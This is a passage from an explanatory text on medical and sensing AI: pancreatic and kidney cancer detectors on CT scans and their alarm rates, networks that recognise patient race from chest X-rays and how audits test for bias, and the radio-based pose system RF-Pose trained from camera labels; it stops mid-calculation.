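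Pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma causes about 466,000 deaths a year. If doctors find it while it is still confined to the pancreas, 40–45% of patients survive five years, compared with about 3% once it has spread to distant organs (Li, Bassi et al., 2026, *Early and Prediagnostic Detection of Pancreatic Cancer from Computed Tomography*). Doctors usually find it late. When they suspect it, they order a CT scan (a stack of X-ray cross-sections) with an injected contrast dye that makes a tumor stand out from the tissue around it. Without the dye, tumor and tissue can be almost the same shade of gray. Hospitals also take huge numbers of scans without dye for other reasons, such as lung screening, and many of these include at least part of the pancreas.

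### How PANDA got its labels

PANDA looks for pancreatic tumors on CT scans taken without contrast dye, a task experts had long considered impossible. Cao, Xia and colleagues trained it on scans of 3,208 patients from a center in Shanghai (*Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning*, 2023). For the 2,270 patients with a tumor or other lesion, the label came from pathologists who had examined tissue removed in surgery, rather than from radiologists reading the scans. The other 938 patients were labeled normal because they still had no pancreatic disease two years later.

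A diagnosis does not show which part of a scan matters, and a small tumor takes up very little of the scan, so PANDA also needed outlines of the lesions. The patients had been scanned both with and without dye, so an experienced radiologist outlined each lesion on the scan with dye, where it was easier to see. Software then aligned the two scans and transferred the outline to the one without dye. Like the OCT labels attached to retinal photographs, these outlines added information from a more revealing image to a less revealing one.

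PANDA first locates the pancreas, then looks for a lesion in it and finally decides what type of lesion it is. For the second step, training minimized

total error = outline error + 0.3 × diagnosis error.

The outline error measures how far PANDA's outline departs from the transferred one, and the diagnosis error measures how wrong PANDA is about whether the patient has a lesion. The researchers then set the cut-off so that PANDA would flag only about 1% of normal patients.

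Pathology establishes what a lesion was, but these patients had surgery because someone had already found the lesion. The training set therefore included cancers that are hard to see without contrast dye, but none that every test had missed.

### PANDA against 48 radiologists

Cao and colleagues tested PANDA on 291 other patients from the same center, 108 of whom had pancreatic cancer. They also gave the scans without dye to 33 radiologists from 12 institutions, set no time limit, and told them that tumors would be more common than usual. The radiologists recognized 58.5% of the cancers on average, with a specificity of 91.0%, compared with 92.6% and 97.3% for PANDA. The task was evidently possible for people, but some trainees found fewer than one cancer in five.

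At least a month later, the same readers reviewed the scans again, this time with PANDA's outlines and probabilities. Their average sensitivity rose to 79.0% and their specificity to 94.1%. Trainees and general radiologists improved the most.

Another 15 radiologists, all pancreas specialists, read the same patients' scans with dye. They recognized 79.6% of the cancers, so PANDA did better even without the dye. It could surpass them because the diagnoses it was trained on came from pathology, not from specialists' readings. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the specialists, who knew only each patient's age and sex and would normally also have a medical history and blood tests. On 5,337 patients from nine other centers, PANDA's sensitivity for pancreatic cancer was 90.1% and its specificity was 95.7%.

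A chest scan often stops partway through the pancreas, so a tumor can lie outside the image. PANDA flagged 75% of patients whose cancer lay entirely below the last cross-section, using secondary signs such as a widened pancreatic duct, the tube that drains the organ. A radiologist could not confirm the tumor from such a scan but could check the duct.

### Trying it on everyone who came in

Test sets full of tumors show little about how well a system works when almost everyone is healthy. Cao and colleagues therefore installed PANDA at the Shanghai center and ran it on stored scans of 16,420 consecutive patients from December 2021, more than half of whom had come for routine checkups. It found 42 of the 44 known pancreatic cancers, and 56% of its cancer alarms were correct, which implies about 33 false alarms.

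PANDA also flagged other kinds of lesion. Counting all kinds, it raised 156 alarms about patients whose records showed no pancreatic lesion. A panel of specialists reviewed these and found that 80 of the patients did have some disease in or near the pancreas. The other 76 were false alarms, but radiologists could easily dismiss 70 of them.

Twenty-six of the lesions PANDA found had gone unnoticed at the patient's first visit. Thirteen were cysts or similar benign growths and six were inflammation, but one was a pancreatic cancer. Routine care had since found eight of the 26. The researchers invited the other patients for an MRI, but only one came during the COVID-19 pandemic. That patient, aged 57, had a 1.5 cm tumor of a different type, which surgeons removed to try to cure the patient.

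The reference standard in this test was weaker than the one used in training. It consisted of the diagnoses doctors had made by the time of the study, which ran from July to October 2022, at most ten months after the scans. A patient whose cancer had not been diagnosed by then counted as healthy, even if the cancer surfaced a year later. PANDA's result for that patient was therefore scored as correct if it missed the cancer and as a false positive if it detected it.

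That second kind of error matters more when a system is retrained on its mistakes. Cao and colleagues retrained PANDA partly on its false alarms and misses from this test, which cut false alarms by more than 80% in a further 4,110 patients without lowering sensitivity. If any of the supposed false alarms were cancers that had not yet been diagnosed, the retraining trained PANDA to ignore the early signs it was built to find. This test had too few doubtful cases to do much damage, but a hospital that retrained its system every few months would take the same risk each time.

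### Scans from before the diagnosis

Researchers can test early detection more directly by finding patients with pancreatic cancer and retrieving scans they had for some other reason months or years before their diagnosis. The diagnosis provides a label that was unavailable when the scan was taken.

Li and colleagues did this with a system called ePAI, which reads CT scans taken with contrast dye. They trained it on scans from 1,598 patients at Johns Hopkins Hospital, using pathology and two-year follow-up, and on synthetic tumors that a generative AI model added to scans. A synthetic tumor needs no labeler, because the software that inserts it also records where it is. The software can also make the tumor very faint, so the system trains on tumors near the limit of visibility.

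The researchers then collected scans of 159 patients taken 3 to 36 months before diagnosis. Radiologists had not reported a suspected pancreatic tumor on any of the scans. ePAI flagged 75 of the patients (47%), a median of 347 days before diagnosis.

ePAI may have flagged some of those 75 patients by chance. It pointed to the correct part of the pancreas (head, body or tail) in about 56 of them (75%) and to the wrong part in about 19. In tests at other hospitals, it had wrongly flagged 12% of normal scans. At that rate, it would also flag about 19 of 159 scans even if none contained any trace of cancer. This match is only rough evidence, because false-alarm rates differed between hospitals and a random alarm sometimes points to the correct part.

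Mayo Clinic reported a higher rate for its own system, REDMOD, which measures hundreds of features of tissue texture and structure. Its researchers tested REDMOD on nearly 2,000 scans that had originally been read as normal, including some from patients who later developed pancreatic cancer. It flagged 73% of the cancers, at a median of about 16 months before diagnosis. Specialists who reviewed the same scans found just over half as many, so their rate must have been a little under 40%. On scans from more than two years before diagnosis, REDMOD found nearly three times as many cancers as the specialists. Mayo Clinic's announcement did not include a false-alarm rate, and the 73% is hard to interpret without one.

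The study included only scans on which the original radiologists had missed the cancer, so comparing their zero detections with ePAI's 75 would be unfair. Li and colleagues made a fairer comparison by asking 30 new radiologists to read 13 of the early scans, mixed with 63 scans of small tumors at the time of diagnosis and 99 normal scans. The readers later repeated the task with ePAI's help. The table shows the share of cancers recognized in this study and in PANDA's.

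| Scans | Readers alone | Readers with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PANDA: no dye | 58.5% | 79.0% | 92.6% |
| ePAI: small tumors, at diagnosis | 34.2% | 53.8% | 90.0% |
| ePAI: before diagnosis | 5.4% | 12.3% | 30.8% |

The last figure in the table is based on four scans out of 13, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 13% to 58%. The middle row suggests that the study underestimated how often radiologists find tumors. Doctors in ordinary practice had found all 63 of its tumors, because a scan counted as "diagnostic" only if they had, but the study's readers found about a third. The readers viewed the scans as videos in the first round and knew only each patient's age and sex, whereas a doctor in a clinic may already have reason to suspect a problem in the pancreas.

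### Overlooked signs and invisible ones

A radiologist can miss an early cancer whose sign is visible to anyone who looks in the right place, or one whose sign is too faint for a person to recognize even with the location marked. These two kinds of miss need different remedies.

Radiologists often overlook early signs of cancer. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which experts re-examined early scans, often knowing that the patient had later developed cancer. The experts found a widened duct, a shrunken pancreas or another early sign in 16% to 71% of the scans, depending on the study. The original radiologists had been looking for something else, often under time pressure. An alarm that marks the spot is well suited to these misses, because the radiologist can look again and judge the sign directly.

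The same figures imply that between 29% and 84% of early scans showed nothing that these experts could recognize. The true share may be higher, because an expert who knows that a tumor later appeared in, for example, the tail of the pancreas may mistake an ordinary irregularity there for its beginning. A stricter test would mix in scans of people who stayed healthy, mark a spot on every scan, and ask the experts which spots became tumors. If they did no better than chance, they could not see the signs well enough to check an alarm.

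Li and colleagues describe all 159 of their early cancers as visible in hindsight, but some may not have been. A radiologist re-examined each scan before it entered the study, partly to confirm that it showed no focal lesion. They also say that some scans may not contain a clear tumor. ePAI did not directly detect the tumor in 84 patients, but it marked secondary changes, such as a widened duct, in 85% of them. A doctor can confirm that a duct is wide, but this does not confirm the cancer, because ducts also widen for other reasons.

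When doctors cannot see the sign a system detects, they also cannot tell whether it is responding to disease or to a shortcut, like the clues in knee X-rays that let a model guess who drinks beer. ePAI's training data contained at least one possible shortcut. Its normal scans came from kidney donors, 99% of them scanned before 2010, while its cancer scans dated from 2003 to 2020. Using old normal scans served a good purpose, because any hidden cancer would have had years to become apparent, but it meant that differences between older and newer scanners could help separate the two groups. ePAI's specificity was 98.7% on kidney donors from the same hospital and 88.0% on normal patients elsewhere. Scanner differences may have contributed to the drop, but kidney donors are also unusually healthy, which could explain much of it.

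### How many alarms would be false

As with macular edema, the share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common the disease is. If a proportion p of people have it, and a system has sensitivity s and specificity c, then

share of alarms that are correct = sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)).

Li and colleagues estimate that 51–90% of ePAI's alarms would be correct in high-risk groups, where 3.6–4.4% of people have the cancer. In the general population, where they estimate that 0.014–0.03% of people have it, only 0.4–5.6% of alarms would be correct. Both estimates use the specificity measured on kidney donors. The table repeats the calculation for 100,000 people, first with the lower specificity from other hospitals, then with both that specificity and the 47% sensitivity that ePAI achieved on scans from before diagnosis.

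| Group and assumed accuracy | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk (4%), as at Johns Hopkins | 3,884 | 1,248 | 76% |
| High risk, as at other hospitals | 3,880 | 11,520 | 25% |
| High risk, cancers not yet diagnosed | 1,887 | 11,520 | 14% |
| General (0.03%), as at Johns Hopkins | 29 | 1,300 | 2.2% |
| General, as at other hospitals | 29 | 11,996 | 0.24% |
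| General, cancers not yet diagnosed | 14 | 11,996 | 0.12% |

In the high-risk group, an alarm justifies another test under any of these assumptions. In the general population, with the specificity found at other hospitals, about 12,000 healthy people would receive an alarm, and doctors would find at most 29 cancers.

PANDA's figures are better. Cao and colleagues expect 11 correct alarms and 100 false ones per 100,000 adults, so about 10% of alarms would be correct. They note that this exceeds the 4.4% for mammograms, which doctors already recommend. The estimate assumes a specificity of 99.9%, measured on 4,110 patients after retraining and excluding alarms caused by other diseases around the pancreas. That specificity corresponds to only about four false alarms in a group that size, so it is imprecise. At 99.7%, the lower end of the confidence interval, there would be 300 false alarms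 per 100,000 adults, and only 3.5% of all alarms would be correct.

RADAR, an AI system built at the University of Cambridge, looks for kidney cancer on low-dose CT scans taken without contrast dye. Its developers trained it on more than 1,300 paired CT scans and tested it on 3,999 people from the Yorkshire Kidney Screening Trial. In results published in December 2026, it flagged all 13 confirmed cancers (Faisal, 2026, *Cambridge AI Detects All 13 Kidney Cancers*). Its specificity was 93.4%, which means about 260 false alarms, or 20 for every cancer. With so few cancers in the test, the result is also compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 75%. RADAR found all five benign tumors in the group but only four of the eight lesions that needed further assessment, and the four it missed were all 18 mm or smaller.

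RADAR detected a 2.3 cm mass that the trial's readers had missed. The detection did not help the patient, who was already under medical follow-up when the researchers reviewed the finding. It shows that the trial's readings were an imperfect reference standard, and that any cancer missed by both RADAR and the doctors could still be missing from the count of 13.

### What to do with an alarm nobody can check by eye

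A cautious doctor might act on an alarm only after seeing something suspicious at the marked spot. That policy helps the doctor catch overlooked signs, but not signs that stay invisible even when the doctor knows where to look. The readers in these studies seem to have leaned toward it. If they had accepted all of ePAI's correct alarms on the early scans, they would have recognized at least 30.8% of the cancers. They recognized 12.3%, up from 5.4% without help, so they achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement. With PANDA, where the tumors were larger and easier to confirm, readers achieved about 60%.

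How much readers should trust ePAI's alarms depends on how common cancer is among the people scanned. Accepting every alarm would have worked well in that study, where 43% of the scans contained cancer. ePAI correctly flagged about 61 scans and wrongly flagged about five, so more than nine alarms in ten were right. In a general clinic, where cancer is much rarer, fewer than one alarm in 400 might be right. Readers who learned in the study to trust ePAI would be badly misled there, and accepting every alarm would send thousands of healthy people for tests.

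Doctors already act on results they cannot check by eye, such as blood tests. They use the test's accuracy in similar patients to estimate the probability of disease, then decide what to do next. They can treat an alarm from ePAI or REDMOD the same way if its error rates have been measured in similar patients. If the probability of cancer after an alarm is 25%, another examination is clearly worthwhile. If it is 0.24%, another examination is probably not worthwhile unless the patient has another reason for concern, such as a recent diabetes diagnosis. Li and colleagues therefore suggest combining ePAI with clinical risk scores or laboratory tests.

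The next examination has to supply information that the first scan lacked. For an alarm from PANDA, that can be a CT scan with dye, an MRI scan or endoscopic ultrasound, in which a doctor passes an ultrasound probe down the throat to image the pancreas from close by. ePAI's alarms are harder to follow up because they concern scans that already used dye, so repeating the same scan at once would add little. A biopsy can settle whether there is cancer if an image shows where to aim the needle. Other organs are easier to inspect, such as the colon, which a doctor can view directly with a camera. AJMC's *AI Model Flags Colorectal Cancer on Routine Noncontrast CT Scans* (2026) describes a similar system that found 86.6–88.2% of colorectal cancers in real-world tests.

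Follow-up is affordable only if enough alarms are correct. Cao and colleagues put the price of ten follow-up examinations in Shanghai at $1,264 to $1,685. If one alarm in ten were correct, that would be the cost of finding one cancer. If ePAI were used in the general population with the specificity found at other hospitals, only one alarm in 413 would be correct, and follow-up examinations would cost about $52,000 to $70,000 per cancer found. Prices in Western countries may be higher, and these figures leave out biopsies and the worry caused to people who turn out to be healthy.

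A clear follow-up examination does not prove that an alarm was false, because the cancer may be too small for that test as well. Suppose an alarm in a high-risk patient has a 14% chance of being correct, and the follow-up test detects half of such early cancers and never gives a false positive. After a clear result, the chance is

0.14 × 0.5 / (0.14 × 0.5 + 0.86) ≈ 7.5%.

That is still almost double the patient's initial 4%. The sensible response is to scan again after some months, and Li and colleagues also recommend closer surveillance over an immediate biopsy when there is no clear tumor. Waiting can be hard on the patient, but it eventually provides the missing label.

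Hospitals can use the same delay to learn how far to trust a system. They would need to record every alarm when it is raised, including those that doctors overrule, and follow all the patients for several years. If only the alarms that convince a radiologist lead to further tests, the hospital will collect good evidence about visible signs and very little about invisible ones. It will also record overruled alarms as mistakes unless doctors happen to find the cancer while they are still following the patient.

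Trials are starting to collect such evidence. Mayo Clinic is running a prospective study, AI-PACED, that combines AI analysis of routine scans with long-term follow-up of people at elevated risk, and counts false positives and clinical outcomes as well as early detections. RADAR has not reached that stage. Its scans came from a prospective trial that added abdominal scans to lung screening. *Abdominal non-contrast Computed Tomography scanning to screen for kidney cancer* (Stewart, Godoy and Farquhar, 2025) reports high uptake and satisfaction in that trial. RADAR's alarms did not guide anyone's care in the trial, and its predicted savings of 44% in cost and 29% in radiation come from a simulation.

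Such trials also need to establish whether earlier alarms save lives. Cao and colleagues cite a median survival of 9.8 years for high-risk people whose pancreatic cancer was found by screening, compared with 1.5 years for those diagnosed outside it. Part of any difference like this is an artifact, because survival is counted from diagnosis. Diagnosing patients 347 days earlier, ePAI's median, would raise 1.5 years to almost 2.5 even if every patient died on the same day as before. Trials could avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to have their scans checked by AI or not, then comparing deaths in the two groups.

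## Race read from X-rays: a signal overseers cannot see

The cancer detectors pick up signs that radiologists miss, as intended, but medical AI systems can also pick up information that nobody wants them to use. Neural networks can predict a patient's self-identified race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists had assumed was almost impossible. A network trained to find disease might therefore let race influence its diagnoses, even if every disease label it learned from was correct. An overseer cannot see race in the X-ray, so they have to check for this influence indirectly.

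### How well networks recognize race

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. They used three large collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford and one from Emory University. The networks' AUC was 0.91 to 0.99, even at hospitals that had supplied no training data. Networks that distinguished only Black from White patients reached 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

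People do much worse at identifying race from X-rays. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), three radiologists with over ten years' experience judged 480 chest X-rays. They recognized sex fairly well but did barely better than chance on race. They had not practiced the task, so training might improve their results.

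Gichoya and colleagues checked whether the networks were relying on some familiar difference between racial groups by trying to predict race from each such difference without the image.

| Information available | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Disease labels | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.91–0.99 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
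| Mammogram | 0.81 |

None of these is a sufficient explanation, though each may contribute. The networks also did about as well on X-rays without any disease finding. Black patients may have denser bones on average, but clipping the brightest parts of the image, where bone appears, still left an AUC of about 0.95, though some bone may have remained visible.

Networks could also detect race in severely degraded images. After a filter removed the broad shapes and left only fine texture, they still recognized race in images that the radiologists on the team could no longer identify as X-rays. The AUC stayed above 0.95 at a resolution of 160 × 160 pixels, and predictions beat chance even at 4 × 4. In most cases, one ninth of the image worked almost as well as all of it. Developers therefore cannot remove the signal by covering one part of the X-ray.

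### Clues from how the X-ray was taken

Gichoya and colleagues presumed that the Boston and Stanford hospitals had imaged patients of all races in the same way. Later work casts doubt on this. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites a 2024 Nature Communications article in which Lotter identified technical settings, such as the view, as major contributors to race recognition. Patients who can stand are usually X-rayed from back to front, while those too ill to stand are often X-rayed from front to back. If the groups differ in how often they get each view, the view is a clue to race.

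Sutariya and Petersen also cite Burns and colleagues, who predicted race from the number of pixels in each shade of gray, with no information about shapes. Both machine settings and the patient's body affect those counts.

*RadDiff* (2026) looks for such clues with an AI system that describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ. It compares images that a classifier had confidently labeled White or Asian, and attributes race recognition largely to non-biological differences. This is suggestive, but the classifier may not have relied on those differences. Gichoya and colleagues' networks could also still recognize race when all the images came from one hospital or one type of equipment. How the X-rays were taken is probably part of the explanation, and the rest is unknown.

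### Containing, encoding and using race

People often confuse three claims. An X-ray *contains* race if a network can learn to predict race from its pixels. A disease model *encodes* race if someone can predict race from the numbers it computes on the way to a diagnosis. It *uses* race if its diagnoses depend on that information. Gichoya and colleagues showed that X-rays contain race. They wrote that AI models "appear to make use of this capability", but inferred this from unequal error rates in earlier studies and did not test it.

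Researchers usually use a probe to test whether a disease model encodes race. The model turns each X-ray into a list of numbers called features, and its final layer combines them into a score for each disease. To make the probe, researchers replace the final layer with a new one and train only that layer to predict race.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, showed how little a successful probe proves. They ran the same probe on four versions of a network, with these results on the Stanford X-rays:

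| How the network was trained | AUC of the race probe |
|---|---|
| To detect disease, on all patients | 0.78–0.80 |
| To detect disease, on White patients only | 0.77–0.79 |
| To classify everyday photographs | 0.77–0.79 |
| Not at all (random settings) | 0.67–0.75 |

The network trained on photographs had never processed a medical image, yet a probe could predict race from its features about as well as from the disease model's. The probe's success is therefore not evidence that the disease model learned to recognize race.

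A small example shows why encoding does not imply use. Suppose a model has two features,

x₁ = d + r and x₂ = r,

where d is the amount of disease and r is 1 for Black patients and 0 for everyone else. A probe can read race perfectly from x₂. If the final layer computes x₁ − x₂, the score is d, and race has no effect on it. If the final layer uses x₁ alone, the score is d + r, which is one point too high for every Black patient. The probe gives the same result for both models. An engineer who deleted x₂ to make the first model "color-blind" would turn it into the second.

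To look for signs that the disease models used race, Glocker and colleagues trained another network to predict disease, race and sex together. It predicted race much better than the probe did, with an average AUC about 0.17 higher, but detected disease no better. The features that best separated the races varied largely independently of those that best separated sick from healthy patients. The researchers found no strong evidence that the disease models used race. They found some statistical associations between race and the disease scores, and warned that their methods could miss weak effects.

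Race may matter more in foundation models, which developers train on large image collections and then adapt to many tasks. RSNA's *AI Chest X-ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* (2023) reports that in one such model, the features related to disease detection differed significantly between Asian and Black patients.

### Removing race from the features

A more direct way to test whether a model uses race information in its diagnoses is to remove that information and see whether the diagnoses get worse. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, ran this kind of test for 24 patient characteristics, using 230,697 X-rays from the Boston collection and six pretrained models. For each characteristic, they fitted a linear formula that predicted the model's features from that characteristic, and subtracted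 the predicted part. They then trained a new disease classifier on what remained and measured how far its AUC fell.

| Characteristic | AUC of the probe | Fall in disease AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was harder to read from the features than race, but removing it from them did twelve times as much damage. Heart failure often occurs with findings such as fluid in the lungs, so its traces in the image help to predict them. Across all the characteristics, how strongly a characteristic was associated with a finding explained about half of the variation in the damage, and how strongly the features encoded it explained very little more.

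These results count against the idea that a model will rely on race simply because its features reveal it. But the subtraction removed only what a linear formula could capture, and a more flexible classifier still recovered race afterward with an AUC of 0.91. Kim and colleagues' disease classifier was linear and could not easily use the remaining information about race, but a model with all its layers trained for diagnosis might. The test also measures accuracy, so it could miss a use of race that shifts patients' scores without changing how accurate the diagnoses are on average.

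### Comparing errors across groups

Overseers can also compare a model's error rates across patient groups without examining its internal workings. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021) found that models more often classified sick patients as healthy when the patients were female, younger, Black, Hispanic or insured by Medicaid, the US program for people with low incomes.

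Glocker and colleagues examined the same kind of error using one cut-off for everyone. They then resampled the test X-rays so that the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and disease prevalence. The table gives their results for Boston.

| | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for recognizing a healthy X-ray | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| X-rays with disease called healthy, original test | 19% | 17% | 25% |
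| X-rays with disease called healthy, matched test | 20% | 19% | 21% |

Most of the gap came from differences in who was in each group, but this was not true of every diagnosis. On the matched Stanford X-rays, the model detected fluid around the lungs in 72% of cases among Black patients and 78% among White patients.

Models often have equal AUCs across races but unequal error rates. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues tested 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals. No model had a statistically significant racial difference in AUC at either hospital. But the false-alarm rate differed significantly between races in 107 models at one hospital, by a median of 12 per 100 X-rays without the finding, and in 54 models at the other, by a median of 6. The researchers found the same pattern in 299 more models, including some pretrained on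 racially balanced data and some built on an untrained network.

The biased model in the example above, which scores patients as d + r, would produce this pattern. As in the knee example, adding the same amount to every Black patient's score doesn't change the AUC within that group, but it pushes more of them over the cut-off. The pattern can also arise when a model doesn't use race, if the groups differ in age, other illnesses or the way they were X-rayed.

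Suppose a model misses 30% of disease on X-rays of standing patients and 10% on X-rays taken in bed. If 70% of one group's X-rays and 50% of another's are of standing patients, the model will miss 24% of disease in the first group and 20% in the second, even if it cannot recognize race. Setting separate cut-offs for standing and in-bed X-rays so that the model misses 20% of disease on each would close the gap. Lotfinia and colleagues report that Lotter reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis this way. Unlike separate cut-offs for each racial group, this method does not require knowing a patient's race at the time of diagnosis.

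Yang, Liu and colleagues found that CheXzero, a foundation model, had larger gaps in underdiagnosis between patient groups than radiologists did when reading the same 666 Stanford X-rays. This is weak evidence about race, because the test set would include only about 36 X-rays of Black patients if it had the same racial mix as the full collection.

Small groups also make gaps look larger than they are, because the best group will beat the worst by chance even if the model works equally well for all of them. This may partly explain why Kim and colleagues found an average AUC difference of 0.069 between the best and worst of four racial groups, which seems to contradict Lotfinia and colleagues. When Kim and colleagues averaged over diseases, the groups' AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.752 to 0.767. Removing race from the features barely changed the difference between best and worst.

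### Corrections that do not travel

Developers can train a model to have smaller gaps between groups. Some methods give more weight to the group with the worst results. Others train a second network to predict race, sex or age from the disease model's features, and penalize the disease model when those predictions are accurate.

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested several such methods in 3,456 models trained on the Boston X-rays. The methods worked well on X-rays from the same hospital. For example, they could close a 20-point gap between age groups in the share of enlarged-heart cases missed, with little change in AUC. But fairer models were sometimes worse in other ways, such as giving risk estimates that were accurate for one group but not another.

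The improvements often disappeared at other hospitals. The researchers compared fairness in Boston with fairness elsewhere for 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient characteristic. In eight, the models that were fairer in Boston clearly tended to be fairer elsewhere. In three the relationship was weak, and in five it was reversed. Moving a model to a new hospital can change its error rate more for one group than for another. At Stanford, one model trained there wrongly declared sick women and sick men healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

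Choosing the model whose features revealed least about the patient's group worked better, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Models that encoded more about race, sex or age also tended to have larger gaps. Yang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models use this information as a shortcut. The correlation alone cannot establish that, because something else about the training could increase both the encoding and the gap. When Kim and colleagues removed the information, accuracy and the racial gap changed little. The two results are hard to reconcile fully because Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained whole networks and compared errors at a cut-off, while Kim and colleagues left the networks frozen and mainly compared AUCs.

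Sutariya and Petersen changed the input instead. They trained a disease model on Boston X-rays cropped to a box around the lungs, then tested it in Boston and at Stanford. At Stanford, cropping lowered the race probe's AUC from 0.62 to 0.59 and hardly affected disease detection. The average racial difference in disease AUC fell from 0.078 to 0.068. In Boston, the probe performed as well as before, and the racial difference rose slightly. Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them hid more of the race signal at Stanford, but also lowered disease AUC there from 0.74 to 0.70.

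Hospitals therefore need to repeat the checks on their own patients. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, one of the 2024 study's lead researchers, also advises them to train models on their own data when they have enough of it.

### Knowing what to look for

An overseer who cannot see race in an X-ray can still train a probe, alter the input and compare errors, but each of these checks requires a list of which patients belong to which group. Only two of the six chest X-ray collections that Yang, Zhang and colleagues used record race, so Stanford was the only place they could test whether racial fairness carried over from Boston. Ojukwu, Mamah and colleagues (2026), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, cite a review that found too little reporting of race in studies of AI devices authorized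 by the US Food and Drug Administration. Even when race is recorded, a group may have too few patients to analyze, as Gichoya and colleagues found with Native American patients.

Comparing errors also requires disease labels that are equally reliable for every group. Kim and colleagues' labels came from software that extracted them from radiologists' reports. Suppose radiologists find 80 of 100 cases in one group and 95 of 100 in another, and a model finds exactly the same cases. Measured against the reports, the model has a sensitivity of 100% in both groups, so the gap doesn't appear in the audit. Glocker and colleagues note that resampling the test set cannot correct errors of this kind.

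The overseer must also suspect the right characteristic. For years, few people had reason to check disease models for race, because radiologists believed that X-rays did not show it. Knee X-rays contain clues about who drinks beer, which no hospital would think to check. Testing a long list of characteristics helps only if the list includes the right one, and the extra tests produce more false alarms. *ShortKit-ML* compares 13 methods for detecting shortcuts, and three of them always reported a shortcut in test data that had none. Kim and colleagues' list of 24 characteristics included heart failure, which affected the diagnoses far more than race did. An audit that tested only race, sex and age would have missed it.

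## Radio signals labeled by cameras

Radiologists can label X-rays even though they can't see everything in them, but a plot of radio reflections shows only colored blotches, and nobody can mark a person's elbow on it. Engineers therefore also film the scene, use a vision network to find the elbow in the picture, and train a radio network to give the same answer. They call the vision network the teacher and the radio network the student. The teacher's labels are cross-modal, like the tumor outlines transferred from scans with dye, but no person draws them. A student trained this way can detect people its teacher cannot, but it can also learn to overlook those people.

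### How RF-Pose learned from a camera

*Through-Wall Human Pose Estimation Using Radio Signals* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes RF-Pose, a system that locates people's joints from radio reflections alone. It transmits a signal a thousand times weaker than WiFi, at frequencies that pass through walls and bounce off people. Two rows of antennas, one horizontal and one vertical, produce 30 pairs of images per second showing how much signal returns from each distance and direction.

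The images are coarse because the antennas can only separate directions about 15 degrees apart, which is nearly 80 cm at three meters. The body also reflects these waves like a mirror, so an arm at the wrong angle reflects the signal away from the antennas and briefly disappears from the images. The network therefore works from 100 consecutive pairs of images, or 3.3 seconds. With only six pairs, its accuracy fell by half.

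To get labels, the researchers attached a web camera to the radio and recorded more than 50 hours of everyday activity in 50 places around their campus. The camera and radio recordings matched in time to within 7 milliseconds on average. From the camera images, an existing vision network called OpenPose produced a map for each of 14 body points, such as the head or the left knee. Each map gives every pixel a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the body point is to be there.

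The radio network learned to produce the same maps without the pictures. Training minimized the cross-entropy, summed over all the pixels:

−[T log S + (1 − T) log(1 − S)],

where T is the teacher's score and S is the student's. For any given T, this is lowest when S equals T. (The paper prints the formula with S and T exchanged. This is probably a slip, since that version would push every score to 0 or 1.) After training, RF-Pose no longer needed the camera.

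### Testing it where the camera saw nothing

The researchers tested RF-Pose in places where it had not been trained. For scenes in view of the camera, people marked the joints by hand in 1,000 images. For scenes behind a wall, the researchers set up eight more cameras with a view of the people there. They marked the joints in all eight views, calculated each person's 3D pose, and worked out how it would look from the camera beside the radio. This gave them another 1,000 test images. They used none of the through-wall recordings for training.

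The measure was average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a system finds more of the real people and reports fewer false ones. A detection counts as correct only if its joints are close enough to the true ones, so the score depends on how close they must be.

| System and scene | AP, loose match | AP, strict match | AP, average of ten levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPose, in view | 77.8 | 72.6 | 68.8 |
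| RF-Pose, in view | 93.3 | 70.7 | 62.4 |
| RF-Pose, through walls | 85.0 | 66.1 | 58.1 |

OpenPose failed completely behind walls. RF-Pose did almost as well through walls as in plain view, although the comparison is not exact because the through-wall scenes had at most three people and the visible scenes had up to 14. A wall weakens the radio signal but preserves its structure, so a person behind a wall produces a signal similar to that of a person in front of it.

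The student also beat its teacher, OpenPose, on people in plain view when the test was lenient. OpenPose sometimes drew skeletons on posters and on reflections in windows. The radio signal showed no person in those places, so the student had little chance to learn these mistakes. It did worse than OpenPose on strict tests because its radio images were coarse, and it also failed in other cases, such as when people were behind metal cabinets or stood close together.

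### Which misses a student inherits

Zhao and colleagues report that nobody was behind a wall in the training recordings. If someone had been behind a wall and within range of the radio, the camera would not have shown them, and training would have pushed the student to ignore their reflections.

A short calculation shows when such misses do lasting harm. Let p(x) be the probability that a person is present when the radio signal is x, and let e(x) be the probability that the teacher marks a person who is present. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey, calls e(x) the propensity score. If the teacher never marks a person who isn't there, then

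probability of a mark, given x = e(x) × p(x).

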